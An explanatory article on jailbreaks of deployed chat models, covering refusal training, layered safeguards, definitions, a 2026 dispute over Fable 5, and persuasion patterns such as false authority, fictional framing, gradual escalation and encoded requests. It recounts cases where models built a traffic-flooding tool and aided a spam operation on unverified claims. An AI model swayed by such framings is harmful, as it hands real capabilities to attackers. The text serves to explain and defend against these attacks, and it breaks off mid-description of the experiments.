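# Jailbreaks of deployed chat models, and how familiarity affects their use

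## How chat models are trained to refuse

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI chat model to fulfil a request that its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. The model must already be able to fulfil the request. Developers add refusals to a model that keeps most of its abilities, and how they do this explains much of why refusals sometimes fail.

The word "jailbreak" may come from Unix "jails", which confine a program to one part of a computer's file system. It became common after 2007, when iPhone owners began removing Apple's limits on what software their phones would run. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and within weeks users were sharing prompts known as "DAN", for "Do Anything Now", which asked ChatGPT to play a second chatbot that had no rules and to answer in character. As OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's refusals, users posted new versions, and by February 2023 CNBC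 was covering one that threatened the character with death if it didn't comply. Unlike jailbreaking a phone, which alters its software, jailbreaking a chatbot leaves the model unchanged and affects only the conversation in which someone does it.

Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that its developer has trained never to reveal the ending of a certain mystery novel. The model's training text included the novel and many reviews of it, so the model can name the murderer. When a customer asks who did it, the chatbot politely declines to answer. The customer's question is a trained-against request, meaning one that the developer has trained the model to decline although the model could fulfil it. Any message that gets the chatbot to name the murderer anyway is a jailbreak.

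### Pretraining and post-training

A chat model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. The developer runs a very large amount of text through a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called weights. At each point the network predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct prediction a little more probable. A network that has stored the murderer's identity can better predict the last chapter of a mystery, and stored knowledge of chemistry or computer code helps in the same way. This procedure does not separate out the facts that the developer will later want the model to withhold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists the usual types of training data: public text from the internet, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated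 by other models.

A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because web pages contain both. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in two stages. In the supervised stage, the model learns to imitate examples of good replies. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model which requests to decline.

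*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's version of this training, which the company used for GPT-5. The researchers start with a written specification of which replies are safe for each category of sensitive request. They add the specification to a prompt, instruct a model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A second model filters out the unsafe answers. The researchers then train on the remaining reasoning and answers, paired with the original prompts but without the specification, so that the model learns to reason from the rules without being shown them. For the bookshop, a training example would consist of the customer's question, a short passage of reasoning about spoilers, and a polite reply that doesn't reveal the ending.

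In the reinforcement learning stage each reply gets two scores between 0 and 1, *s* for safety and *h* for helpfulness, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

In an example with invented numbers, a reply that names the murderer might score *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal is fully safe but not very helpful, so it might score *h* = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2. A reply that withholds the ending, explains why, and offers to talk about the detective or recommend a similar novel might get a reward of 0.7. A reply full of heavy hints might score *h* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.5, for a reward of 0.4. Over many rounds of training, the model comes to favor the third kind of reply.

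Earlier safety training treated each prompt as either safe or unsafe and rewarded the model for complying or refusing accordingly, so a lot depended on how the user came across. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness with o3, an OpenAI model trained in this way. It fully answered a technical question when the wording was neutral, but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious. To test the new method, they trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training and tried them on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four replies to each. The version with the new training was safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe as the other when the intent was plainly harmful or innocent.

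### Dual-use requests

Dual-use requests are hard to judge because both legitimate and malicious users have reason to make them. For example, a book club organiser preparing questions about the final chapter and a prankster who wants to spoil the novel for a friend may send the same request to a bookshop's chatbot.

Such requests are common in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity uses of its Fable 5 model into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The high-risk dual-use category includes work that security professionals do every day. According to Anthropic, whether this work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. A chat model has little access to that information. It has the text of the conversation, but users can lie about who they are.

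Under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the test is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to doing harm. The policy allows a general overview of a sensitive subject but not detailed, actionable steps. This is sensible, but *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a study of how models handle dual-use prompts, found that keeping an answer high-level does not reliably make it safe. In the bookshop, for example, a reply that discusses only the novel's themes could still reveal the ending by mentioning a son's betrayal among them.

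Training a model to refuse more often would prevent more harmful answers, but the model would also turn away more harmless requests like the book club's. Still, a model can improve on both counts. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones.

### What safety training leaves in place

Safety training mostly changes what a model is disposed to do and leaves its knowledge in the weights. The best evidence for this comes from jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests in which staff at the government body posed as attackers and tried to get forbidden answers out of leading models. Their most general jailbreaks drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. A prompt cannot add expert knowledge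 to a model's weights, so if safety training had erased that knowledge, the attackers would have got refusals or nonsense.

Developers can also try to keep the knowledge out of the model by removing certain documents before pretraining. The UK AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning some harmful capabilities while preserving benign ones, but considers it unclear how precise the technique can be in practice. The bookshop's developer would have to find and delete the novel, every review that gives away the plot and every forum thread about the last chapter. The chatbot then couldn't discuss the book with a customer who had finished it. Training the model to decline takes less work and is more flexible, but it leaves the knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak can reach it.

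### The layers around a deployed model

Developers know that trained refusals sometimes fail, so they add other safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this "defense in depth", in which no single mechanism protects perfectly but together they make the model very difficult to misuse. A message to a well-defended service goes through roughly the following stages, in this order.

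**System prompt.** The message is added to standing instructions that the developer, or the business running the chatbot, has placed ahead of the conversation. The bookshop's instructions might include a reminder that staff never discuss endings. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on openly harmful requests in seven languages, with its other production safeguards switched off. Anthropic judged 94.67% of the replies harmless without a system prompt, and 99.53% harmless with the system prompt from its consumer website. Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose only slightly, from zero to 0.34%. Both tests used the same weights, so the results show how far the text around a request can shift a trained disposition.

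An **input classifier** is a smaller, separate AI system that checks for harmful content and can block the exchange. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards use two steps. First, a probe, which is a lightweight detector attached to the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. This makes "input" a slight simplification. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. For biology, Anthropic gives its classifier written rules for what to block and what to allow, and has rewritten them to exempt benign uses in more detail.

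Classifiers err in both directions, and Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably innocent. It calls this buffer a safety margin. A bookshop classifier with a wide margin would block any question that mentioned the final third of the novel. The customer might still get a reply, because on most interfaces requests flagged on Fable 5.1 go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

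**The model's own reasoning and refusal.** If nothing has blocked the message, the model works out its reply. Current models typically write out intermediate reasoning first. Safety training takes effect at this stage, when the model reasons about the rules it learned in training and then answers, answers in part or declines. The requests it refuses can vary by customer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a setting in which the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk.

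Another check, the output classifier, examines the model's reply. It can catch what a check on the question would miss, because an innocent-looking question may still lead to a reply that contains the murderer's name, which is easy to spot.

Some misuse becomes apparent only after the fact, or only across many conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system at Anthropic that appends a short instruction after each reply, asking Claude to assess the conversation. The result records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. Since June 2026 this has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. A company that finds such misuse can ban the account, so a user may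 lose access even after a jailbreak succeeds.

Several of these layers sit outside the model, so a developer can change them without retraining it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations with a legitimate need in those fields can apply for Mythos.

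### When anyone can download the weights

All of this assumes a closed model, which customers send messages to but which runs on computers the developer controls. Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run, which removes most of the layers. Whoever downloads the weights writes the system prompt, can switch off the classifiers, and has no account for the developer to review.

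An open-weight model keeps its trained refusals when it is downloaded, since they are part of the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques can remove them cheaply. The developer also can't fix weaknesses in copies that people have already downloaded. Someone with the weights therefore has much less need for a jailbreak. Persuasive prompts matter most for closed models, which users can influence only by sending messages.

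### Attack success rate

Researchers who test these defences usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the refused content. If testers send the bookshop's chatbot 100 messages meant to get the ending and seven of the replies reveal it, the rate is 7%.

Results depend on how replies are judged. The judge is often another AI model, and judges differ in strictness. In its tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose to grade conservatively, and marked down many replies about illegal drugs that discouraged their use but included procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have passed some of them. The UK AI Security Institute also cautions that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it doesn't capture whether the information is correct. For example, a bookshop chatbot asked to reveal the culprit in a novel could comply but name the wrong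 suspect.

Whether a study counts messages or customers matters at least as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5% and twenty attempts, the chance is about 64%. Two studies of the same chatbot could therefore correctly report 5% and 64% if one counted single messages and the other counted customers who were willing to try twenty times. The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts are rarely independent.

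## What counts as a jailbreak

Anyone who counts successful jailbreaks has to decide first what one is. People use the word loosely, and in June 2026 a disagreement over whether one finding deserved it helped to take two of the world's most capable models offline for nearly three weeks. A usable definition has four conditions:

- The model is able to fulfil the request.
- The developer meant the model to withhold what the request asks for.
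- The user changes only the input, meaning the material they send to the model.
- The model delivers the withheld content.

### Testing the conditions on the bookshop

Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's chatbot who the killer is in a mystery published last week, long after the developer collected the training text. The chatbot declines, but the customer keeps pushing and it eventually names a character. If it was guessing, the answer is made up, which is a different kind of failure from a jailbreak because the chatbot had no information to withhold. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a person who needs to ask usually can't check the answer.

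An odd prompt isn't a jailbreak unless the developer meant to prevent the answer. A customer who coaxes the chatbot into writing a limerick about the cash register has broken no rule. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early and influential analysis, uses the term "restricted behaviours" for what a model's safety training teaches it to avoid. To be sure they were testing such behaviours, Wei and colleagues started from prompts that OpenAI and Anthropic had judged unsafe. Restricted behaviours are often harmful, but they don't have to be. The paper includes a model inventing personal details about itself, and spoiling a novel would qualify too.

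A jailbreak changes only what the user is allowed to change, which distinguishes it from reconfiguring the model. *Jailbroken* assumes an attacker who can chat with the model and choose new wording based on its replies, but can't see the weights, edit the system prompt or alter earlier messages. By this standard, a customer who finds a wording that works has jailbroken the chatbot, but an employee who deletes the no-spoilers rule from its instructions has not. The limit depends on the service, however. A business that buys access to a model often writes the system prompt itself, so for that business the system prompt is part of the input.

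Whether the model delivered the content sounds like a simple matter of fact, but researchers have defined it in several ways. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, gives a formal version. Let *P* be a request that the model *M* would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation *T* to get a new prompt, *P*′ = *T*(*P*), and the model replies with *R* = *M*(*P*′). The jailbreak succeeds if

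Judge(*R*, *P*) = true,

which means that the reply fulfils the original request. The judge never looks at *P*′, because the transformation may have changed the prompt so much that it no longer resembles what the attacker wanted. If the customer's rewritten message seems to be about something else entirely, the chatbot might answer it perfectly and still give away nothing about the murder.

Researchers must also decide how good a reply has to be to count as a jailbreak. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success for the attacker. They did not score accuracy, because they were studying how refusals fail, and noted only "anecdotally" that the answers often seemed accurate. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) is much stricter. It requires a reply to be relevant, factually correct and complete enough to use, with any steps in an order that works.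 A chatbot that agrees to spoil the novel and then names the wrong suspect fails this test but would have counted as jailbroken under Wei and colleagues' 2023 criterion. The newer paper accepts that such a reply is still a policy failure, and offers its criterion as a supplement to looser ones. That seems right, because the chatbot's refusal failed even though the customer didn't learn the ending.

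### Things that resemble jailbreaks

In a prompt injection, text from a third party takes control of a model that someone else is using. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot reads publishers' web pages to answer questions about new titles, and one publisher hides a line on its page telling any AI to recommend that publisher's books. A customer who asks an honest question and gets a biased answer is the victim of the attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The chatbot also needn't produce anything forbidden, since recommending books is its job.

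People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, a collection from his blog, the software developer Simon Willison complains that he keeps seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. He also criticises the US standards agency NIST for treating jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection in a 2024 report on attacks. The confusion is partly because the two can occur together. For example, the hidden line on the publisher's page could get the chatbot to reveal an ending to a customer who never asked for it.

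Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. A model trained on enough examples of a chatbot discussing endings will stop declining to discuss them. *Refusal Tokens* (2024), a paper on controlling how often models refuse, counts fine-tuning as one way to jailbreak a model. This broader usage groups problems that need different remedies. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so everyone who uses that copy of the model gets the altered behaviour, not just one customer in one conversation. It also requires access to the weights or to a training service.

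Use that the developer has permitted isn't a jailbreak either. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two verification programmes for giving vetted users access to Mythos 5.1, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. If a vetted security team gets help from Mythos 5.1 that Fable 5.1 would have refused, it hasn't bypassed a safeguard, because Anthropic didn't mean to withhold that help from the team. A team that lied on its application obtained access by fraud, which is a serious problem but not one that a better classifier would solve.

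Finally, some requests lie outside the policy. Anthropic leaves game cheating and web scraping out of the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers, though separate classifiers cover some of the topics on its out-of-scope list. It also doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, and it publishes these prompts itself. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt, along with screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects, including explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. That position follows from Anthropic's policy in the case of the system prompt, but the screenshots are harder to dismiss without knowing how much useful detail the answers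 contained.

### Whether the user's intent matters

*SoK* calls a jailbreak an "adversarial procedure" and evaluates it by whether the reply fulfils the malicious intent expressed in the original prompt. The judge can read that intent in the text, but the person's motives may be different. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found that 28% of its sample had deliberately jailbroken a chatbot. Many wanted to explore its limits, entertain themselves or get information it had refused to give.

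A definition that required malice would exclude many of these people. It would also imply that red-teamers, whom developers invite to attack their models, never find jailbreaks. If a prankster and a book club organiser send the bookshop's chatbot the same message and both get the ending, the developer has the same weakness to fix.

An input can arguably be a jailbreak even if the user isn't trying to get round a refusal. Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt, which leaves out a customer who stumbles on a successful wording without knowing that endings are off limits. But the same wording would work for somebody who did know, so it makes more sense to call the input a jailbreak and say that the customer found it by accident.

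Whether a conversation counts as a jailbreak can depend on the user's circumstances even when it doesn't depend on their motives. Suppose the shop lets its chatbot discuss the ending with customers who have finished the book. Two customers say they have finished it, in exactly the same words, but one is lying. The chatbot tells both who the culprit is. Only the lying customer has jailbroken it, by getting something the shop meant to withhold, and the transcripts don't show which customer that was.

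### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart, to a small group of trusted partners. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and the government found out almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the treasury secretary, and he told the secretary he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

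On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model without its approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

The government said its concern was national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries presumably could too. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration did not consider other companies' models a similar threat because they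 had not reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of dismissing the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

If the safeguards are all that separates the public from an unusually capable hacking tool, it is reasonable to worry about a small hole in them even when little has come through it, because the next one may be larger.

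Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had produced nothing dangerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the results it had seen as a few minor software flaws that were already known. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, the release of new models would essentially halt. Anthropic's later tests supported its claim about danger, because many less capable models could identify the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

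A party with a stake in the results ran these tests, though dozens of security experts made the same point in an open letter, covered in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They also questioned whether the results were offensive capabilities, but most of them had not read Amazon's report.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the research after Anthropic gave her a copy. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then did several steps by hand to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. She didn't consider this a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes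 every day, and a model that couldn't help with this would be worse at repairing software.

The bookshop has a mild version of the same problem. Suppose it wants its chatbot to correct factual mistakes in customers' reviews. If a reviewer blames the wrong suspect, the chatbot has to name the right one to correct the mistake properly. The shop can forbid this, but then its chatbot will be worse at correcting reviews.

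Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report at that point, so the public account of its contents comes largely from her and Anthropic.

Whether this was a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic meant to withhold, since the researchers changed only the input and the model was clearly able to do the work. A developer can withhold something that its competitors' models provide, so the comparison with weaker models doesn't settle the question by itself, but it is relevant because Anthropic's rules refer to what other models can do. Under the policy Anthropic published in July, Fable 5 should not find flaws that other widely available models would miss. Finding flaws that those models can find is low-risk dual use, and fixing simple or already identified flaws is benign. Under that policy, the safeguards were never meant to block most of what the Amazon researchers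 obtained.

The exploit demonstration fits this defence less well. The same policy lists exploit development as high-risk dual use, which Anthropic expected to block. Every tested model could write the demonstration, which makes it less dangerous but doesn't mean the policy allowed it. Anthropic also published these categories after the dispute began, so they are imperfect evidence of where it would have drawn the line on 9 June.

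### The fix and its cost

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and the two sides later gave different accounts of the visit. A US official told Axios, for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), that the company had wanted to prove the problem was already solved. The official said that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, found the first changes inadequate and prompted more. According to Anthropic, researchers from the center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts may be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still fail against the one technique at issue. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

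The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for the increase. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that this was the harm she had predicted, because routine coding and debugging is defenders' daily work. She argued that most organisations that need such help will never qualify for Mythos.

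Anthropic later moved some way towards her position. It allows Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, to look for software vulnerabilities, but still not to develop exploits for them. Partly because of this change, Anthropic expected its cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session in its coding tool. Much of what set off the dispute in June would count as ordinary use of Fable 5.1. If what counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer means to withhold, the developer can eliminate some jailbreaks by changing its policy.

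### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's account of the dispute relies on a distinction between what its classifiers block and what it wants to prevent. Some cybersecurity requests are clearly harmful, some are clearly benign, and many are ambiguous. Fable 5's classifiers blocked the harmful and ambiguous requests, along with a safety margin of requests that were probably innocent. Anthropic had made this margin much larger than at any previous launch.

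*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that safeguards lowered Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it handled itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to it. The second comparison is rough because the diverted tasks may have been harder. Diversions can become less frequent as classifiers improve. In August 2026, an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards cut diversions of biology questions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

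Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak reaches the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests beyond it, but not the core harmful behaviours. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks some specific harmful behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours with one method.

In the bookshop example, the classifier blocks every question about the last third of a mystery. A customer who gets the chatbot to describe the weather in chapter 30 has found a minor jailbreak. A customer who gets it to name the murderer in a single novel has found a narrow harmful jailbreak, at least by the shop's standards. A prompt that works on every mystery in the shop is a universal jailbreak.

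Anthropic placed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in the minor category. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote more bluntly in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". The two descriptions differ mainly in what they count. A wide safety margin makes bypasses of the classifier more likely to be harmless, so a headline that mentions only the bypass leaves out the most important fact, which is whether it was harmful. But the developer decides where the margin ends and real harm begins, and it has an interest in calling a jailbreak minor.

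Anthropic's categories also mix how harmful the unlocked behaviour is with how much of it one method unlocks. On 12 June the company called Amazon's finding "narrow", and by 30 June it was calling the finding minor, a stronger claim. Anthropic's later severity score rates capability and breadth separately, along with two other factors.

"Universal" is the term developers most often use to reassure the public, but evaluators have set different thresholds for it. In a red-teaming exercise that Anthropic reported in early 2025, participants had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, so one that worked on nine would have counted as a failure. No participant succeeded. Willison was disappointed by this goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. In its June 2026 statement, Anthropic described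 a universal jailbreak more loosely, as a method that can "very broadly" bypass the safeguards and unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities, and gave no numerical threshold.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it consistently works across a wide variety of harmful queries. They cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of such jailbreaks in two of four leading models. This doesn't necessarily contradict a developer's report of none, because the models differed and a method could meet one of these definitions and fail another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rubrics, and that a finding one company puts in its top category might matter little to another. Even Anthropic's reports are hard to compare over time.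 For Fable 5 it said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, while for Fable 5.1 it said it had no evidence of a "critical-severity" one.

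## How prompts persuade a model to help

The simplest jailbreaks give the model a reason to answer. In August 2026 Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, described prompt logs that hackers, spammers and other malicious users had left on computers. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery in them. Most of the time the person claimed to be allowed to do what they were asking for, and the model complied. These logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so more skilled attackers may use cleverer methods.

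A refusal rests on several judgements. When the bookshop's chatbot declines to name the murderer, it in effect judges that the answer would spoil the book for somebody, that this customer is no exception to the rule, that its reply would give the ending away, and that nothing earlier in the conversation has settled the matter. Each common pattern is meant to replace one of these judgements with what can for now be called a belief that favours helping.

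### The purpose is good

Some prompts try to convince a model that answering would do no harm. A customer might tell the chatbot that she is studying how mystery writers plant clues, that she wants to protect a grieving friend from a distressing last chapter, or that she is testing whether the chatbot leaks endings.

A model can't simply ignore a user's stated purpose, because the statement is often true and, with dual-use requests, the purpose may decide whether helping is right. But it can check whether the purpose requires the forbidden content. The grieving friend needs to know whether the book deals with bereavement, which the chatbot can answer without naming anyone. The student of clues could use a novel whose ending isn't off limits, and a refusal gives the tester her result.

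In the Talos logs, people often described their work as part of a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which companies pay for reports of flaws, and models then helped them without much further vetting. One person asked for a tool to flood a target with traffic from many machines, claiming to be stress-testing the protection on a home network. The model asked some questions about the target and then built the tool. Later messages mentioned Android TVs, and the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model objected from then on, but it had already delivered the basic tool. Models should therefore keep checking a stated purpose against later details, though a late check may not prevent much.

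### The asker is entitled

Many rules have exceptions, so a user can claim to be one without disputing the rule. For example, if a shop's chatbot is told not to give spoilers for a novel, a customer might say that he is the novel's editor or the shop's manager. He might also claim that the shop dropped the rule that morning.

The source of the claim is the most useful thing for the model to notice. If the shop changes its policy, it can say so in the system prompt, which customers can't edit, so a customer's message announcing a new policy doesn't carry the shop's authority. The model can also consider whether the claim makes sense. The editor of a mystery, for example, wouldn't need to ask who did it. Claims about a profession are harder to judge from the text alone, which is one reason developers check credentials outside the conversation, as Anthropic does for Mythos.

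Claims of ownership were among the most common methods that Talos saw, and in many cases saying that one owned the equipment was enough to get the model's help. In one case, a man was running a bulk email operation. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for his service and that a subject line about their "account" would mislead them. He replied that the addresses belonged to the service's own former users, and the model reversed its assessment entirely based on this unverified claim. It even explained away evidence against the claim, suggesting that dataset names that pointed to other companies were just labels an internal team had chosen.

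A model's own status may also affect how it responds to authority. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) describes simulated conversations in which AI agents with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests. A chatbot told that it is the most junior assistant in a shop might give in more easily to a customer who sounds like the boss.

### The content is not real

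Fiction and role-play prompts try to convince the model that its reply wouldn't really give anything away. A customer who wants a chatbot to spoil a novel might ask for a short scene in which two booksellers gossip about the last chapter. She might also give the chatbot a persona, as the DAN prompts did, so that any spoiler would seem to come from the character.

Most requests for fiction are harmless, and a model that refused them all would be useless to novelists. The bookshop's chatbot could write a good scene about a spoiled ending by inventing a different murderer. It should check whether its reply would still give away the withheld information without the story around it. A reader can follow a working recipe that appears in a play, and a piece of gossip that names the real murderer spoils the book. Using a persona doesn't change this, because the customer reads the reply whichever character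 delivers it.

### Helping is already under way

The remaining pattern makes a refusal seem inconsistent with what has gone before. It comes in at least three forms:

- **Gradual escalation.** The customer asks about the setting, then about the suspects, then about which alibis hold up. No single question asks for the murderer, but the answers eventually leave only one candidate.
- **Earlier agreement.** The chatbot gives away the ending of a minor short story, and the customer then asks for the novel as if it were the same sort of favour.
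- **A document to complete.** The customer supplies an unfinished review that plainly leads up to the murderer's name and asks the chatbot to finish it.

All of these techniques exploit a model that judges each message by how small a step it is from the one before. The model should consider everything the conversation has already revealed and what the next reply would add. Having helped once does not oblige it to help again, and if the earlier help was a mistake, that is a reason to stop.

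Looking at the whole conversation doesn't help when the steps are spread across separate ones. Some people in the Talos logs divided risky work across several sessions and files, and a model that sees only one session can't connect the parts. Account monitoring can, so it is a better defence here than the model's own judgement.

### Methods that hide the request

Other jailbreaks offer no reason to help. They put the request in a form that the safeguards may fail to recognise, such as an unusual language or an encoding. If a customer asks for the ending in a language that rarely appeared in the chatbot's safety training, the chatbot may fail to connect her message with the rule. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a technique that used encryption to conceal malicious instructions.

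A persuaded chatbot recognises a request for the ending but wrongly excuses it, so better judgement about excuses would help. When the request is hidden, the chatbot doesn't recognise it, and the remedy is better recognition, for instance by training the model to refuse in more languages or by checking the reply, where the murderer's name may appear in plain text.

Real attacks often combine an excuse with a hidden request, largely because deployed models have several layers of defense. A classifier that looks only for forbidden content may block a request however good the excuse is. Hiding the request may get it past the classifier, but the main model usually has to work out what the request means in order to answer, and can then still refuse. A user who writes in a rare language might therefore also claim to be translating a novel into it, which gives the model a reason to help and explains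 why the message looks strange.

Mild wording can hide the purpose of a request, but it also suggests that the purpose is acceptable. Talos describes one group that built its platform around neutral wording, so that agents carried out innocuous-looking requests without the full context. It may be impossible to tell which of the two effects led the agents to comply.

### Earlier catalogues of persuasion

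The idea of jailbreaks as persuasion became prominent with *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Zeng and colleagues treated models as human-like communicators and studied what an ordinary person could achieve by talking to them. Most safety research at the time treated models as machines and focused on algorithmic attacks by security experts. Zeng and colleagues built a taxonomy of persuasion techniques from decades of research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, and linked each technique to the research behind it.

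*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, counts forty persuasion techniques in thirteen strategies in an earlier work. Its own shorter list groups persuasive methods into appeals to logic and evidence, appeals to authority and norms, appeals to emotion, favours and past cooperation, claims of urgency or scarcity, and outright coercion. The research organisation FAR.AI has a much finer catalogue, with 67 building blocks.

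These lists mostly describe how a prompt applies pressure, whereas the four patterns above describe what the model would have to believe. Appeals to authority fit the claim that the asker is entitled, and appeals to past cooperation fit the claim that helping is already under way, but urgency doesn't clearly fit any of the four. A customer who says that her book club starts in five minutes makes stopping to consider seem like a bad idea, but she gives the chatbot no reason to think that spoilers are allowed. The DAN prompt that threatened its character with death is similar. Sorting by belief therefore covers the common patterns but leaves out some pressure that doesn't depend on a belief about the request.

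### The Wharton experiments

Measuring how much each technique in a taxonomy adds requires a controlled experiment. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, working with the psychologist Robert Cialdini, have run two large experiments testing seven principles from his book *Influence*, a well-known account of why people say yes.

The preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), covered 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that didn't reason before answering. Persuasive prompts raised compliance from about 33% to 72%.

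The main study, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues' *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), used three newer models with reasoning switched on: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each request asked for help making a regulated drug or chemical. For every principle the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran each combination 500 times:

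3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompts × 500 = 126,000 conversations

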